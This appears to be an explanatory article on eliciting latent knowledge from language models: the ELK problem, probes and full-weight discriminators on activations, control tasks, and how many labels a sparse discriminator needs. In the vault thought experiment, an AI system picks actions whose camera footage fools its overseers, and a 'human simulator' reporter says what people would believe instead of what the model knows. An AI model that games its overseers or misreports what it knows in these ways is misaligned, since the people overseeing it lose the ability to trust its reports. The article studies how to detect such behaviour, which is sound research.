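# Recovering latent knowledge from a model's activations with a trained discriminator, and how much data it takes

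## What is latent knowledge, and why not simply ask the model?

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model represents internally and can use, whether or not its answers state it. For instance, a language model may internally represent a sentence as false while writing it. Getting such information out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation, set out in December 2021. One proposed solution is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its answers. Researchers run the model on examples whose truth they already know and train the discriminator to tell the true ones from the false ones.

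### Weights, activations and neurons

A neural network turns an input into numbers, uses arithmetic to transform them in a series of stages called layers, and turns the final numbers into an output. The numbers it multiplies by along the way are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. A program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

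Activations are the numbers a network's layers compute as they process an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

A language model splits the sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer then updates every list using the lists of earlier tokens. In an invented model with only four numbers per token, the list at the full stop might be (0.2, −1.3, 0.9, 0.0) after the tenth layer. With "France" in place of "Italy", it might be (0.3, −1.2, −0.8, 0.0), where only the third number has changed much. If that number differed in the same way between thousands of other true and false sentences, a researcher could use it to tell whether a sentence was true without asking the model. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, and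 only experiments can show whether any single number separates true sentences from false ones this clearly.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. The word usually refers to a hidden unit in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token's activations separately. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

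Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data, usually on far fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People write or rate answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of answers people approve of more likely.

Researchers often grade a discriminator by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose it gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a discriminator with a high AUROC may still set the threshold between "true" and "false" in the wrong place.

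### What it means for a model to know something

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, Gerlach's notice of a talk by Christiano, gives a simple example. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may infer the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, because those quantities help it predict. It would then use them to compute its output, but the output would contain only pixels.

Harder cases require a test of what counts as knowing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that defined the problem, offers no formal definition and relies on informal signs. One important sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact about the world, and that the model achieves a lower loss because of this. A number that correlates with the truth but that the rest of the network does not use would not count. The report also looks for evidence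 that the model understands the question, for example that it can predict how people would answer a wide range of hypothetical questions about the same subject. It sets aside borderline cases and considers only wrong answers that are plainly wrong, such as "yes" when asked whether a stolen diamond is still in the room.

These signs are easiest to apply to very capable models. Christiano thinks that saying what a model knows is always subtle, and more so for weaker models. A strong model definitely knows many things, so a failure to report one of them is easier to spot. He sees no latent knowledge in a linear regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, but he thinks even a three-layer linear network has some. Experiments on small models therefore need to be interpreted carefully, since a discriminator may pick up a signal that few people would call knowledge.

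Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the original report did not specify whom the knowledge is hidden from. They take it to be the person who asks the questions. In their example, a drone streams its camera and LiDAR (laser-ranging) data to an operator, who receives everything the drone's AI receives but cannot interpret a cloud of laser points. The AI may then have a much better idea of the shape and distance of nearby objects, even though nobody has withheld any data.

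### Why the model's answer may not settle the matter

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is some version of asking it. This is reasonable in some contexts, but training shapes a model's answers, like its other outputs, for a purpose that may not be accurate reporting.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the point with an imagined exchange. Someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. When the person asks whether this is true, the model answers that it is only a superstition. A model trained purely to predict text can give both answers without malfunctioning, because each is how such text usually continues. Adding "tell me the truth" may well help, but only because it changes which text is likely to follow.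 It could also backfire, since people tend to use those words when they expect a lie.

Fine-tuning on human judgements would probably get rid of the mirror answer, but it rewards whatever answer the judge accepts. When the judge can check the facts, that is the true answer. Christiano and colleagues devised an example of what can happen when the judge cannot.

### The diamond in the vault

A vault holds a diamond. Its defences are too intricate for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a prediction model, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the cameras would then record if the system carried out those actions. A search program runs many sequences through the model. People judge the predicted footage, or a second model imitates their judgement, and the system executes the sequence whose footage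 looks best.

Some sequences look good even though the diamond is gone. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The search does not favour sequences that keep the diamond over those that only keep its image. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could get past those too. They also consider it dangerous for people to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

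The prediction model, however, predicted the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must have taken the tampering into account, because to predict that a camera will show a diamond that is no longer there, the model has to represent, somewhere in its computation, whatever makes the camera show it. The model contains the fact the owner needs, but the video it outputs does not show it. Solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge means finding a way to train the model to report such facts when asked.

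### Two reporters with the same score

The natural approach is to add a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to the same model. It shares the computation that the prediction model uses to infer what is happening, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on episodes simple enough for them to label confidently, including some with clumsy, obvious tampering. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the episodes become too complicated for anyone to judge.

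Two different kinds of reporter could get a perfect score in this training. A direct translator converts the model's own representation of where the diamond is into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that.

| Episode | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary night | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
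| A clumsy theft in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A theft behind a flawless false image | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can correctly label the ordinary night and the clumsy theft, but not the theft hidden by the false image, which is the only episode where the two reporters give different answers.

A direct translator can still be wrong. If a thief fools the prediction model itself, the translator will pass on the model's mistake. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish honesty, which is accuracy about what the system believes, from truthfulness, which is accuracy about the world. Elicitation aims at honesty, and it is useful where the system's beliefs are better than ours.

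Training on answers that people approve could produce either the direct translator or the human simulator. If the labels are correct, both have the same loss on the training examples, so the result depends on which is easier for gradient descent to find. The translator may be easier because the prediction model has already located the diamond, but the translation could also be difficult. Astral Codex Ten relays the example of a model that represents the world as individual atoms, where picking out "the diamond" could be more complex than imitating a person's reasoning. Errors in the labels favour the simulator. If a labeller mistakes a fake for the real diamond, the simulator makes the same mistake and matches the label, while the translator answers correctly and is penalised.

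Friedl and colleagues formally prove part of this argument. They model the training environment as a causal diagram in which human feedback can depend only on what the humans observe. They then prove that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This does not show that such training usually fails, and the paper identifies circumstances in which correct feedback does give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem also does not rule out methods that select a model by how it arrives at its answers.

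### Training a discriminator instead

Researchers can instead train a discriminator on the model's internals, rather than rely on what the model says. They gather cases whose truth they can establish independently, run the model on each, and train the discriminator to separate true from false. They then apply it to cases where they don't know the answer. The discriminator may be a small classifier that reads recorded activations, or a complete copy of the model with retrained weights.

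The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected this to work at least on toy problems. In ARC's November 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes a grid world in which a robot can push around some rocks and a diamond. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate under the diamond reports weight. After 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting layout and the robot's actions. The task is then to distinguish runs in which the readings look right because the diamond stayed where it was from runs in which other objects of the same colour and weight replaced it. Christiano writes that "simply training a distinguisher should work" here, because there is very little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator.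 His prediction was about toy problems, which he contrasted with more challenging cases.

Whether the method also works on a large language model depends on whether the model's activations contain the information, how many labels the discriminator needs to find it, and whether what it finds is something the model knows.

In the simplest case, a single neuron would represent whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues think answers would then be relatively easy to get, either by searching through the neurons by hand or by fine-tuning with a penalty that favours simple, sparse solutions. They expect more difficulty when a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals.

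The number of labels matters because trustworthy labels are expensive and each additional one could contain a mistake that rewards the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues give a rule of thumb: if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. A method that needs only a few hundred examples would tolerate a higher error rate, and people could check each label much more carefully.

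Even a discriminator with a perfect score may not be reporting what the model knows. Its training rewards only agreement with the labels, and a capable model is likely to represent what people believe as well as what is true. Christiano and colleagues raise this worry even for the single neuron, which might represent "a human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its connections to other neurons might expose the difference. Its readings on correctly labelled episodes would not expose that difference if people could see what happened in every episode, because what they believed would then match what was true.

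## How is a discriminator trained on a model's internals?

Researchers label each prompt 1 for true or 0 for false. They can then train a probe, which leaves the model's weights frozen, or a full-weight discriminator, which is a copy of the model in which training can change every weight.

Since the aim is to recover knowledge, the prompts should cover only things the model knows. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) screened for this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They asked Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, whether each email in a dataset was spam, and kept only the emails where it favoured the right answer. The screen was loose, because it also kept emails on which the model was nearly undecided. For an honesty benchmark, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly before a second prompt pressured it to answer falsely.

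### A probe on frozen activations

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activations from one layer at one token, often the last, because its activations can depend on the whole prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, these activations form a vector h of 8,192 numbers for each prompt. Training then uses only the saved vectors and their labels.

A linear probe turns h into a probability that the statement is true:

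p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each activation, and w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a number between 0 and 1. In the previous section's invented four-number model, "Paris is the capital of Italy" had activations (0.2, −1.3, 0.9, 0.0), and the same sentence with "France" had (0.3, −1.2, −0.8, 0.0). With w = (0, 0, −4, 0) and b = 0.2, the Italian sentence scores sigmoid(−3.4), or 0.03, and the French one scores sigmoid(3.4), or 0.97.

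To find w and b, a program minimises this quantity over the labelled prompts:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the label. The sum, known as cross-entropy, is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The French sentence adds only 0.03 to it, but would add 3.4 if someone had mislabelled it as false. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A k-sparse probe has a stricter constraint and uses at most k neurons. Constraining the probe helps because, with 8,192 weights and only a few hundred prompts, some choice of w will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random. For the same reason, researchers judge a probe on prompts they kept out of its training.

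The researcher also uses held-out prompts to choose a layer, by training one probe per layer and comparing their scores. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that early layers gave little signal, and that probes on late layers transferred to new contexts less predictably than probes on middle layers. They therefore chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's gain in AUROC over 0.5. For example, if the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the first layer that scored at least 0.88. The final score should come from a third set of prompts, because the chosen layer may have scored well partly by chance.

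A simpler probe needs no gradient descent. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements to get μ₁ and those of the false statements to get μ₀, and uses the difference as the weights:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, score = w · h

For the two sentences about Paris, this gives w = (0.1, 0.1, −1.7, 0.0). The true sentence scores about 1.3 and the false one about −1.6. This difference-of-means probe doesn't account for activations that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. A variant, equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, corrects for this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix Σ, so the score becomes (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h.

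Both probes need a single vector, but the relevant information may lie in several tokens. Researchers can average the activations over all tokens, or let an attention probe learn how much weight to give each one:

p = sigmoid(Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ) + b), where aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

The activations at token j are hⱼ. Training fits two vectors, v and q. The vector v scores each token, much as w does in a linear probe, and q sets the token's share aⱼ of the total. The shares add up to 1.

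In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of combining activations across tokens. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. Attention probes did best overall, although simple averaging came close, and probes on the last token alone did consistently worse. But an attention probe's learned weights can cause it to misclassify a prompt. In one case, the word "jammer" got a high score for danger, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. In long prompts, averaging can also dilute a short harmful passage, so in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) replaced the average with the highest-scoring token.

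### A discriminator with all its weights trained

To build a full-weight discriminator, a researcher copies the model, removes the final layer that turns activations into predictions of the next token, and attaches a classification output in its place. The output has the same form as a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w · h(x; θ) + b)

Now h depends on θ, all the weights of the copy, as well as on the prompt x. Each training step runs a prompt through the copy and compares p with the label y. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the last layer's activations is (p − y)w. The program then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how each weight affected those activations. It then shifts w, b and every weight in θ by a small amount, so the same prompt produces different activations on the next step.

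McKenzie and colleagues also trained classifiers this way, as a comparison for their probes, but built them from other models in the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, several of them much smaller. These classifiers judge the text of a conversation without using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, so a good score from one is no evidence about those activations.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant that trains fewer parameters. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain only 131,072. Mallen and colleagues applied rank-8 LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of their models to train them to make deliberate errors, but the same technique can train a discriminator.

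"A discriminator trained on all the weights" could mean either a probe that reads activations from the whole network without changing it, or a discriminator whose training updates every weight. Mallen and colleagues used the first kind when they combined the outputs of probes at every layer to detect unusual behaviour. The second kind has far more trained parameters, as this calculation for Llama-3.3-70B shows.

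| Discriminator | Parameters that training sets |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,193 |
| Attention probe, one layer | 16,385 |
| Linear probe reading all 80 layers | 655,361 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on all attention and feed-forward matrices | about 104 million |
| Full-weight discriminator | about 70 billion |

### Reading an answer or computing it

Suppose a probe correctly classifies statements such as "37 + 48 = 85" from a model's activations. The model may have computed whether the sum is correct, and the probe reads off the result. Or the activations may contain only the digits, and the probe may have learned to add. The probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases, but it would be evidence of latent knowledge only in the first.

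The risk grows with the size of the classifier. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more layers of neurons between the activations and the output, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. This lets it find information that a linear probe would miss, but it can also compute more of the answer itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these random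 tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

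The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The results on random tags show that the large MLP could have reached a high score largely by recognising words and memorising their tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 removed much of its ability to memorise tags and barely lowered its accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, a common regularisation method that switches off random neurons during training, did not reliably help.

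Selectivity also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. If only the probe's capacity mattered, control accuracy should have stayed about the same.

The control also has to suit the task. Hewitt and Liang's version works because words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's tag in training and use it in the test. If each statement appears only once and its label is random, no probe can predict the labels of new statements, however powerful it is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences on small synthetic tasks. On one task, parity, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a probe that computed the parity itself would produce the same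 results.

A better control assigns random labels based on whatever feature the probe might use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict success on a task. These probes could score well by detecting an activation's position in the text. One control gave each position its own random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, and the real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a probe trained on statements about cities, a researcher could give each city a random label and check how well the probe predicts that label in new statements about the same city.

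A difference-of-means probe has almost nothing to tune, so memorisation is less of a concern, but comparing the probe with random directions is still useful. Mallen and colleagues found that random directions fairly often separated true from false reasonably well. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) includes controls with both random directions and random labels.

### The information-theoretic objection

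Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, dispute the distinction between reading and computing. They measure the information that activations R contain about a label T as the mutual information I(T; R), the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A model computes R from the sentence S, and processing can't add information, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from R, so I(T; R) can't be smaller either. Under that condition, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, whatever the model has learned.

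Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because it gives the best estimate of this information. They also object to selectivity because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity then means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. By the same argument, an encrypted message contains as much information as its plain text. Someone looking for latent knowledge wants to know whether the model has already done that computation, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an alternative aim, measuring how easily a probe can extract the information, and recommend it for future research.

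A large enough probe could learn the rules of parity or addition from its training examples instead of reading the answers from the activations. This is less of a problem for facts such as the capital of Ecuador, which don't follow from a rule. If neither Quito nor Ecuador appeared in the probe's training data, even a large probe would struggle to classify "Quito is the capital of Ecuador" without help from the activations. But the probe could still be detecting something other than a judgement of truth, such as how often the two names occur together.

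### Measuring the effort a probe needs

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured in bits how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, she needs to send very little.

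In their online code, Alice sends the first small block of labels with no help from the activations. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are K possible labels and the first block contains t₁ of them, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

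where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next. A probe that learns from few examples makes good predictions early on, so the total is short. One that reaches the same accuracy only after seeing most of the data produces a much longer code.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. Without a probe, each of the roughly 950,000 tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits to encode. With the first layer's activations, the real tags took 96 kilobits in total, about 0.10 bits each, and the random tags took 515 kilobits, about 0.56 bits each. On the word-embedding layer below, before ELMo has used any context, accuracy was misleading because the probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random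 ones.

A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save. It gave similar results. Across ten probe designs on the embedding layer, ranking the real and random tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by code length gave the right order in all ten.

For latent knowledge, a short code is better evidence than a high score because it means a small amount of data or a simple rule was enough to recover the information. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the rule tracks truth or only something correlated with truth in the training data.

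### Baselines

Two comparisons that take less work help show where a probe's accuracy comes from. The first is with a classifier given only the text. When Pimentel and colleagues compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, most of what a probe might seem to find in BERT was already available from the words. BERT's activations improved on fastText for identifying parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For identifying grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's activations did better in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the total uncertainty.

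The same check can expose flaws in a dataset. McKenzie and colleagues used a classifier that only counts words to find and remove training examples whose labels could be predicted from single words. Their probe still relied on single words in some cases. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they deleted "emergency".

The second comparison is with an untrained network, whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the part-of-speech task with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, 97.2% with ELMo's first layer and 96.6% with its second, so training the network hardly changed accuracy. Selectivity separated the three better, at 20.6, 26.0 and 31.4. An untrained network keeps much of a statement's wording but contains no facts, so only the part of a truth probe's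 accuracy above this baseline can come from what the model has learned.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a more direct test. They trained a small language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it the start and end positions but none in between. They then trained a probe to predict the intermediate positions from the model's activations. The probe might learn to execute the program itself, but then it could also learn to do so under different rules, such as with the meanings of left and right swapped. They therefore trained a second probe on the same activations to predict positions under alternative rules that are at least as easy to learn. If the first probe does better, the model must have contributed something to its predictions. Jin and Rinard found evidence that their model had. The test is hard to apply to ordinary facts because the researcher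 must be able to change the rules.

### Why training every weight makes the problem harder

With a frozen probe, the activations always come from the original model. Training changes only how the probe combines them, however long it lasts, and a linear probe can only combine them as a weighted sum.

A full-weight discriminator is a copy of the model whose weights are all trained, so its activations change during training. By the end, its classifications are computed from activations that the original model may never have produced. A good score could mean that the original model already represented the answer, that it represented the relevant information and the copy learned to combine it, or that the copy learned the task from the labels.

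Testing with random labels is unlikely to show whether the original model contained the answer or the discriminator learned it during training. Networks of this size can memorise large numbers of arbitrary labels, so a discriminator trained by updating all the model's weights would probably show low selectivity even if the original model did contain the answer.

Resetting the weights before training is more informative. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) trained all of BERT's weights on three language tasks, starting once from the pre-trained weights and once from random ones. With random weights, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 84.4% on the first task, from 89.9% to 74.5% on the second and from 93.7% to 70.1% on the third, so the network learned much of each task from the labels alone. The gap measures how much pre-training helped, but pre-training can help by making a task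 easier to learn as well as by supplying the answer. Excess description length, which measures in bits the generalisable information a model learns from its labels, addresses this distinction more directly.

The same doubt applies to language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, since they have billions of weights of their own that they could use to work out an answer. LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters, but 104 million is still over 12,000 times as many as a linear probe has, and its corrections alter the activations at every layer.

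A full-weight discriminator's extra flexibility may sometimes be necessary, because a linear probe could miss a fact that the model represents only as a complicated function of many activations. If the discriminator found such a fact, the researcher would need separate evidence that the model represented it before the discriminator was trained.

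## How much data would suffice if the knowledge sat in a few neurons?

Collin Burns, who researches honesty in language models, suggested in an interview that a lying model would have features in its activations that correlate with lying. In the simplest case he raised, a neuron would indicate whether the model is in "deceptive mode". He also said the signal might be more complicated and require a medium-sized MLP on top of the activations to read it.

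If a single neuron carries the signal, we only need enough labels to identify that neuron. If a small group carries it, we also need enough to determine how much weight each neuron should get. In both cases, we can roughly estimate the number of labels by counting the possible discriminators and calculating how many labels it takes to rule out the bad ones.

### Counting the possible discriminators

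Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each, for a total of n = 80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760. Suppose one of these neurons is on when a statement is true and off when it is false. Picking out that neuron takes log₂ n ≈ 21.1 bits. Each true/false label carries at most one bit, so we need at least 22 labels to be sure of identifying the neuron.

A discriminator that uses k neurons needs a choice of neurons and a coefficient for each. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k neurons out of n. With b bits for each coefficient, the total is

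bits = log₂ C(n, k) + kb

Choosing ten neurons one after another would take 10 × 21.1, or about 211 bits. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, and leaves 189.5. Coefficients with 256 possible values take 8 bits each, so ten of them add 80 bits, for a total of about 270.

The details don't change the total much. If the researcher already knew which layer to look in, specifying the ten neurons would take 206 bits instead of 270. If the researcher also had to find the right token among 100, that would add 7 bits, and setting a threshold between "true" and "false" would add 8.

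### From bits to labels

A standard bound in learning theory gives a number of labels, m, that is enough to choose a good classifier from a finite set H. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, credits it to Leslie Valiant's paper founding the mathematical theory of learning from examples. The bound assumes that one classifier in H is right on every prompt and that the prompts are drawn independently from a single source. The learner may pick any classifier in H that agrees with all m labels.

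The idea behind the proof, as Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, explain it, is that random examples tend to eliminate bad classifiers. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate. A classifier with a higher error rate than this agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such classifiers, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). If δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a bad classifier, setting the two equal gives

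m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For ten neurons, |H| is 2^269.5 and ln|H| is 186.8. With 5% error and 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so m = (186.8 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 3,800 labels. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of neurons.

| Neurons used | Bits to choose them | Bits for 8-bit coefficients | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 8 | about 460 |
| 10 | 190 | 80 | about 3,800 |
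| 100 | 1,588 | 800 | about 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 12,600 | 8,000 | about 286,000 |
| All 2,293,760 | 0 | 18.4 million | about 254 million |

The error rate matters much more than the confidence level. For ten neurons, the bound falls to 1,900 labels at 10% error and rises to 19,000 at 1%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 80 more labels.

The bound doesn't account for computing time. There are about 10^57 ways to choose ten neurons from 2.3 million, so no program could test them all. The estimate is useful in practice only if a faster method can find a sparse solution from a similar number of labels.

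### Why 270 bits take thousands of labels

A label provides a full bit only when the remaining candidates split evenly between "true" and "false", which becomes rare as the learner gets closer to the answer. On average, only one label in 20 rules out a candidate that is wrong on 5% of prompts. In the bound, each bit therefore requires (ln 2)/ε labels, or about 13.9 at 5% error. The 269.5 bits account for about 3,740 labels, and the 95% confidence accounts for the other 60.

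If a researcher could always find a prompt that split the remaining candidates evenly, about 270 labels would be enough to identify the exact discriminator. But such prompts may not exist, and the researcher would also have to know the correct answer to each one.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analysed the halving algorithm, where the 270 bits limit the number of mistakes. The algorithm keeps a list of every classifier that fits the labels so far and predicts whatever the majority predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so the algorithm can make at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 269 in the ten-neuron case. It may see many more labels than that, because a correct prediction can leave most of the list intact. At an error rate of 5%, or about one mistake every 20 prompts, 269 mistakes would take about 5,400 prompts.

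The 3,800 labels are enough under the bound's assumptions, but fewer may be enough too. The proof adds up the risk from every bad classifier as if those risks didn't overlap. But two classifiers that use the same ten neurons with slightly different coefficients give the same answer on almost every prompt, so a label that rules out one usually rules out the other.

### The cost of using every neuron

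A dense linear classifier can give every neuron a nonzero weight, so it doesn't have to select which neurons to use. But it needs 2.3 million coefficients, which raises the same bound from 3,800 labels to about 254 million.

That figure is also only an upper limit, but a lower limit grows with n too. Linear classifiers on n input features have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of n + 1, which means that for some set of n + 1 examples, a linear classifier can fit any labels. Ng (2004) uses this fact in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* to show that some linear problems require a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε.

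A simplified case shows why sparse and dense differ. Suppose the neurons' activations are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the rest are unrelated to it. If a researcher measures each neuron's correlation with the label over m labeled prompts, chance alone will give an irrelevant neuron a correlation of about 1/√m in either direction. The largest of n = 2.3 million such chance correlations will be about √(2 ln n)/√m, or 5.4/√m. This drops below 0.8 at around 46 labels, and after that the relevant neuron tends to stand out. If its correlation were only 0.2, this would take about 730 labels.

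A difference-of-means probe, by contrast, keeps all 2.3 million chance correlations. With equal numbers of true and false prompts, its weights are proportional to the measured correlations, so every irrelevant neuron adds noise to the score. The combined noise has a standard deviation of √(n/m), which doesn't fall to 0.8, the weight on the relevant neuron, until m reaches about 3.6 million. The sparse method needs less data because the relevant neuron only has to exceed the largest chance correlation, which grows with the logarithm of n, rather than the combined noise from all of them.

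### Learners that look for sparse solutions

The reduction in labels therefore depends on the learning method as well as the model. Even if ten neurons hold the knowledge, a method that treats every combination of neurons alike may need as many labels as if the knowledge were spread across all the neurons.

The linear probe in the previous section was trained with L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values instead. Suppose 100 neurons always have identical activations. A probe could put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.01 on each, with the same output. Spreading the weight out reduces the L2 penalty from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the L1 penalty at 1. L2 therefore favours spreading weight over many neurons, while L1 doesn't and in practice often sets many weights to exactly zero.

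Ng proved that this makes a large difference to the amount of data needed. Suppose some logistic classifier predicts well using only r of the n inputs. With L1 regularisation, the number of examples needed to come within ε of its performance grows only with log n, and at most polynomially with r, with the size of the weights and with 1/ε. The theorem shows that an efficient algorithm can have the same logarithmic dependence on n, but it doesn't give a number of labels to compare with the 3,800.

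By contrast, he proved that L2-regularised logistic regression can need examples in proportion to n/ε even when only one neuron matters. The method is rotation-invariant, which means that rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Some linear problems require examples in proportion to n/ε, and their inputs can be rotated so that the label depends on one neuron alone. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions after the rotation as before, so it still needs as many examples.

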